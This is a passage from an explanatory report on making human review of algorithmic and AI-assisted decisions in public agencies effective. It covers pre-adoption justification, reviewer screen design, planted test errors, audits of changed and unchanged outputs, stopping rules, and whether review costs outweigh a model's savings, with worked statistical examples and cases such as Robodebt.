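Each remaining error also takes longer to find as error rates fall. A reviewer who spends nine minutes on each reference finds an invented one about every 50 minutes if 18% are invented, but only about every 15 hours if 1% are. A manager could easily decide that the checking is no longer worth paying for, although at the 1% rate a report with 500 references would still contain about five invented ones.

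Software can do part of the job, because checking whether an article exists mostly means searching a database. The AI-text detectors that George describes are less useful here, since they estimate who or what wrote a passage, not whether it is true. Judging whether a real article supports the claim it is cited for is harder to automate reliably. As invented references become rarer, reviewers can spend more time on that question and on whether the writer has left out conflicting research.

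## How to organise a review that catches errors

An agency's policy may require staff to review every output, but the policy is not evidence that they do. An article on the legal website Mondaq separates three things that organisations tend to call a "control". The stated control is the written rule. The operating control is whatever makes the review happen in practice, such as the reviewer's time, information and power to say no. The evidence of operation is the record that lets somebody else confirm that the review happened.

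Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It proposes that organisations test whether their reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection.

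An agency has to know what a review is for before it can test whether the review works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. Counting approvals or training courses doesn't show whether a review meets that standard. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, so many of the measures below are sensible but unproven.

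### Before the agency adopts the model

Green proposes dealing with unreliable reviewers by challenging the model much earlier. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency could not use a model for high-stakes decisions until it had justified the model in writing and won public approval. He would assume human review does not work until the agency shows that it does.

In the written justification, the agency first has to show that the decision should involve a model at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the models became. For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the model, given the stakes.

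| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy model | People decide, with the model's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the model |
| More trustworthy model | The model decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the model's help only where research shows a benefit |

A program that calculates a benefit award from verified figures could belong in the bottom left, while deciding whether a child is safe at home belongs on the right.

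The agency then has to show that its staff can work with the model. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because that is quick and carries little risk, and then the officials who would use the model. No policy he reviewed required such a test before adoption.

These tests can take hundreds of hours of staff time. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of errors that staff catch from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 390 wrong cases for each screen, old and new. If one case in ten is wrong, staff have to review about 7,800 cases across the two screens, which takes 650 hours at five minutes each. The agency could shorten the test by including more wrong cases, but staff would then be more alert than they are in ordinary work.

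In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The department writes a report on the proposed uses and their effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the existing American procedure for regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal and must respond to public comments.

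The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes a similar case to American state governments, arguing that too many leaders consider how to use AI without first deciding whether they should. Many agencies would now be asking that question after AI has been introduced, since by 2024, 59% of state and local government employees reported that their agency had made an AI application available.

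Public approval has its own weaknesses. Amsterdam's Smart Check failed in live use although several bodies had approved it. A government that wants savings may also approve a bad scheme; Robodebt went to Australia's Cabinet as a budget measure. Green's procedure puts the burden of proof on the model, while the existing process, with its own errors and prejudices, continues without having to meet the same burden. Green replies that an agency that rejects a model can still reform the old process in other ways.

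Green offers the Cambridge ordinance as a procedure to copy, not as evidence that approval prevents errors. The stronger argument for the second stage is that agency leaders who have publicly claimed their staff can catch the model's mistakes will find it harder to blame a reviewer who misses one.

### At the reviewer's desk

The Dutch data protection authority published guidelines on human intervention in July 2025. They contain questions for organisations about people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The consultation version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), lists its sources as legal guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and the knowledge of the authority's staff. These sources are a reasonable basis for a checklist, but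 they do not show how many errors each item would prevent.

An official can find an error only if something on the screen or in the file points to it. According to Gaube and colleagues, the information must reach her, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the review failed at the first step because officials could not see why the system had flagged a family. A useful screen for a fraud flag would show the facts that raised the score, the documents behind them, and the documents the model did not use.

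A screen that reviewers like may not make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for people who check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved would help a busy office. The extra confidence could do harm, and an agency that only asked its staff for their opinion would mistake it for an improvement.

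People tend to use advice better if they form a view before they see it. The reviewer would therefore read the file and enter a provisional decision, which the system would lock before showing the model output. She would then confirm or change her decision, and the system would record both versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, suggests measuring how many decisions have such a record and how often the person and the machine disagree.

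The agency could also use the record of provisional decisions to learn how accurate its staff are without the model on the same cases, which it seldom knows. But the reviewer has to work through the whole case herself, so the model saves her little time. An agency could ask for a provisional decision in only a random tenth of cases, which would be enough to compare staff with the model but would give no protection in the rest.

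The time available per case limits every other part of a review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or focus on borderline marks. The study recorded what participants felt, not how many errors they caught, so it doesn't show that their preferred approaches work better.

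An agency can set a realistic review time by asking experienced staff to decide some files without a queue and measuring how long they take. If the median review then takes far less time, most reviewers are probably not reading the files. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the file, because a file can be open without anyone reading it.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalised. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) makes this point using the example of Robodebt employees, who had the power to review debt notices but processed many without a proper check because managers set targets for the number of notices. The remedy is to drop such targets and leave override rates out of staff appraisals. The evidence for this comes mainly from cases like Robodebt, not from trials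 in which an agency changed the targets and counted errors.

Many agencies ask for written reasons only when an official departs from the model. Allegheny County also requires a supervisor's approval for some departures. Either rule makes agreement the easier choice. If the agency instead asks for a sentence of reasons for every decision, and that sentence has to mention a fact from the file that is not in the model output, agreeing takes about as much work as disagreeing. Green includes written justification among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

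A second reviewer is expensive. The European Union paper distinguishes a sequential version, in which one official checks another's decision, from a parallel one, in which each decides without knowing the other's answer. If each independently catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6²). In practice they will tend to miss the same difficult cases, and somebody has to settle their disagreements. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting experiments on whether a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. Two reviewers can also each rely on the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two overseers.

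### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers spend five minutes on each output, correcting 200 of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 190 of the correct ones.

| | Output was correct | Output was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer left it alone | 9,310 | 300 | 9,610 |
| Reviewer changed it | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| All | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

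After the review, 490 errors remain, of which reviewers missed 300 and introduced 190. The work took 50,000 minutes, which is about 833 hours, or 22 weeks for one full-time official. The review produced a net reduction of ten errors, or one for about every 83 hours of work.

The reviewers in this example wrongly change only 2% of correct outputs, but there are so many correct outputs that these new errors almost cancel out the 40% of errors they catch. The net reduction of ten errors also counts all mistakes equally, so the review may be more or less useful depending on which mistakes it corrects and which it adds.

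The agency could not see any of this in its ordinary records, which would show only that staff had changed 390 outputs and left 96% alone. According to the European Union paper, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Such a figure alone proves little about how well reviewers catch errors. If the reviewers in the example had picked 390 outputs to change at random, the agreement rate would still be 96%, but they would have corrected only about 20 errors and created about 370, leaving the agency with about 850.

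### Planting errors

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting test cases in the queue. It takes old cases whose right answer experts have established, changes the names and details, and attaches a wrong output to each. The system prevents decisions on these cases from taking effect. Staff know that the queue contains planted cases but not which ones they are.

Airport screening machines already project pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage and give screeners feedback on whether they spotted them, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another precedent from American laboratories, which have to test samples with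 known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions.

Suppose the agency plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 40%, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049

Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range of roughly 30% to 50%, which means reviewers caught between 150 and 250 of the 500 real errors. Adding the 190 wrong changes to the errors they missed gives a total of between 440 and 540 after review. There were 500 errors to begin with, so the agency cannot tell from this test whether the review reduced them.

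The break-even catch rate is 190/500, or 38%. To distinguish 40% from 38%, the agency would need more than 2,000 planted errors. It can act without that precision, because an estimated catch rate of 30% to 50% already shows that reviewers miss at least half the model's errors, which no agency could learn from its approval records. Around 370 planted errors would narrow the range to five percentage points either side.

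The results are much less informative about individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers each see five planted errors, one who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. An agency should use a single round to judge only the office, and combine many months of results before judging a person.

Results on planted cases may also overstate how well reviewers do on real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among a dozen Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T, and people miss more targets when they are rare. When the researchers added 50 screens with known targets and gave feedback on them, the students also found more Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

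Planting cases improved the work as well as measuring it, which is encouraging. In another experiment, however, participants searched for two different letters, and planted targets helped mostly with the letter planted more often. Further tests suggested that the planted screens worked by making people expect that kind of target more, not through the feedback. An agency that plants only miscalculated earnings may therefore get reviewers who are good at spotting them but no better at noticing a missing letter from a refuge. It can reduce this problem by copying its planted cases from errors found in appeals and audits, and by changing the mixture regularly. Searching for letters is also very different from reading a case file, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

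Planting wrong cases matters more as models improve. With 500 real errors, 100 planted ones raise the share of wrong cases in the queue from 5% to about 6%. If the model made only 100 errors, the same 100 planted cases would double the number of errors reviewers see, which would probably keep them more alert. The measured catch rate would also be less typical of an office without planted cases, so the agency would have to keep planting them for that rate to apply.

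Reviewers are only one stage in catching errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which is about AI companies' own research, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A benefits agency could do the same by planting fraudulent applications before the model scores them. Officials would never see some of these applications because the model would not flag them, so more careful review could not catch them.

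### Checking agreements, changes and cases nobody saw

Planted errors measure how often reviewers miss a mistake, but not how often they replace a correct output with a wrong one. The agency therefore also has to audit both the outputs reviewers changed and the ones they kept. An auditor takes a separate random sample of each and decides every case from the file, without seeing the model output or the reviewer's decision, because she might follow them.

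The following plan for the 10,000 cases assumes 30 minutes to audit each case and 30 minutes for staff to prepare each planted case.

| Check | Cases | Hours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, including preparation | 100 | 58 | Reviewers catch about 40 |
| Audit of changed outputs | 100 | 50 | About 51 changes were right and 49 wrong |
| Audit of unchanged outputs | 300 | 150 | About 9 were errors |

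The agency would learn from the audit of changes that its reviewers had made roughly 150 to 230 wrong changes, which suggests a fault in their instructions or training. The audit of unchanged outputs is less precise. Nine errors in 300 is 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 5.6%, or roughly 130 to 540 missed errors. Estimating the catch rate takes less work with planted cases because each one contains an error, whereas an auditor has to read about 32 unchanged files to find one. But only the audit finds real mistakes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, and lets the agency compensate the victims.

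Decisions that agree with the algorithm also need checking because agencies often review one kind of outcome more carefully than another. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who considers the successful candidate's score and answers but rejects low scorers with a click. An overall audit could find that the manager had read many files, and only a separate sample of rejections would show that the rejected candidates had no real review.

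In 2019 the regulator also advised organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Because routine agreement alone does not meet both conditions, a high agreement rate should lead to an audit of that reviewer's files, with no further action if they show that she was right to agree.

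Audits should also compare groups. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. Officials may use their discretion to treat some groups more favourably than others with the same score, as in Kentucky's courts, and the total number of overrides would not show this.

Reviewers of fraud models and other flagging systems usually see only the cases the model selects, so they can miss bad cases it didn't flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are, though it did not test reviewers. In the earlier base-rate example, the model left 770 of every 1,000 claims unflagged, and ten of those (1.3%) were bad. A random check of 300 unflagged claims would therefore include about four bad ones.

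If the agency found no bad claims in a sample of 300 unflagged ones, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged claims were bad, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Together with the results for flagged claims, the same sample would give the agency the base rate that DWP lacks for advances.

Random investigation is hard on the people it selects, because nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. An agency should first check the records it already holds, then ask for a document, and request bank statements or visit homes only if the earlier steps raise a real doubt. Claimants should receive their money during the investigation. A lighter investigation finds fewer frauds, so the estimate of fraud will be somewhat too low.

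The European Union paper warns that reviewing a sample of decisions after they are made comes too late for the people in the sample and may miss errors affecting everyone else. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the model is uncertain. This is a good way to find errors, but the agency then has to give those cases less weight when it estimates the overall error rate. It also has to include some randomly chosen cases, because the model may be wrong about where the risks are.

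Some mistakes become visible only later. An agency can record what happened to people it refused, such as whether they later proved their entitlement, and link each case to the model version and the official who decided it. Gaube and colleagues call this the systemic layer of oversight, in which people look at combined results, often over days or weeks, and can have the model retrained or the task redesigned. In a letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) similarly required the Dutch tax authority to check periodically for discrimination when it selects people as risks, even after it has tried to prevent it. The letter also allows selection to have significant effects on a person only after meaningful human intervention.

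Appeals supply evidence of errors at little extra cost, although many people with a wrong decision never appeal. The agency learns more from each successful appeal if it checks whether the cause was peculiar to that person. If the cause was a rule or a missing field, staff can search for everyone else affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain. The European Union paper also suggests letting people report faults anonymously and through simple forms, and telling them what changed as a result.

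### When to stop

This evidence is useless if nobody has to act on it. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that public bodies record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. An agency can commit to acting by writing a stopping rule, which specifies a measure, a threshold, the person who must act and the procedure that replaces the model. It should write the rule before launch, when nobody's reputation or savings target yet depends on the model.

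How much an agency should stop depends on the fault. If a lawyer or a court finds that the method breaks the law, the agency should immediately stop using it for every case of that kind, whatever the error rate. This rule would have stopped Robodebt when tribunals first rejected averaging. If the fault affects only some people, a partial stop may be enough. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the affected uses and reports the fault to its supplier.

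Statistical thresholds are harder to set. Suppose the agency measures its catch rate every month and stops the model if the rate is so low that a satisfactory review would have only a 5% chance of producing it. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. An office that has to stop a system that works about every other year will soon learn to ignore the rule. If one bad month leads to an audit and only two in a row lead to a stop, the chance of a false stop falls to about 3% a year. But a real failure then continues for an extra month, which may be acceptable for a tool that sorts letters but not for one that stops people's incomes.

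The agency also has to choose what happens when the evidence is unclear, as in the worked example, where errors after review could be anywhere from 440 to 540. It would keep the model under a rule that requires proof of harm to stop, but drop it under a rule that requires proof of benefit to continue. Green's burden of proof implies the second rule, and Amsterdam took that approach when it ended the Smart Check pilot.

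Stopping the system is realistic only if the staff can still do the work without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise doing the task themselves. It also recommends that reviewers and the person accountable for the system be separate from the team that builds or runs it, since that team has the most to lose from a stop. Laux, whose principles the European Union paper sets out, would go further and limit how long auditors may serve, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check. He acknowledges that such arrangements cannot guarantee a safe system.

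### Whether the review costs more than the model saves

Agencies buy models to save time, but checking reduces the savings. In the worked example, reviewers spend 833 hours and the audits and planted cases add 258, for a total of 1,091 hours. Whether the agency still saves time depends on how long the work took before it used the model.

If officials without a model needed 20 minutes a case, the 10,000 cases took them 3,333 hours. The agency would still save about two-thirds of that after the time spent on every check. But a five-minute review produced almost no benefit in the example. If officials need 20 minutes to review a case properly, the review alone takes as long as the old procedure, and the objection is correct.

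Reviewers might use the same 833 hours better by checking fewer cases more thoroughly. They could read 2,000 files at 25 minutes each. Suppose that with this much time they caught 80% of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs.

| How the agency chooses 2,000 files | Errors in those files | Corrected | Wrongly changed | Errors left in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 80 | 19 | 439 |
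| By a method that finds 60% of the errors | 300 | 240 | 17 | 277 |

Both leave fewer errors than the 490 left by a quick look at everything. The figures depend on the assumption that more time doubles the catch rate, which the agency would have to test with planted cases. The second row also requires a way to predict where the errors are. *Beyond accuracy* tried sending outputs to reviewers according to scores from the model. It covered one task and one model, and cautions that nobody had validated the scores as a measure of confidence in the final answer.

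The agency's choice of model can also change how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system gave better signals of when it might be wrong. On 10,000 cases at five minutes each, the difference would be 80 hours of review, which an agency that compared only accuracy would miss.

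Reviewing a fifth of the cases leaves 8,000 people with a decision that no official considered. The agency cannot do this where the law requires a person to decide each case. Where the law allows it, the agency has to treat those decisions as automated and give people the matching safeguards. Someone who values individual justice will object even if the total number of errors falls.

The savings figure is often incomplete because it leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. If all 490 people with wrong decisions challenged them and each challenge took an official two hours, the agency would spend 980 hours on corrections, more than it spent on the review. If they don't challenge them, claimants lose income or taxpayers fund wrong payments. Robodebt's planners also expected savings, but the scheme ended with a net cost.

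Sometimes the model's costs will still outweigh its benefits, because the decision needs a full reading of the file and the model adds little to it. The agency then has a good reason not to adopt it, and testing it first will have cost much less than finding out after adoption. If the agency would save money only by not checking, the model is not a cheaper way to make the same decisions.
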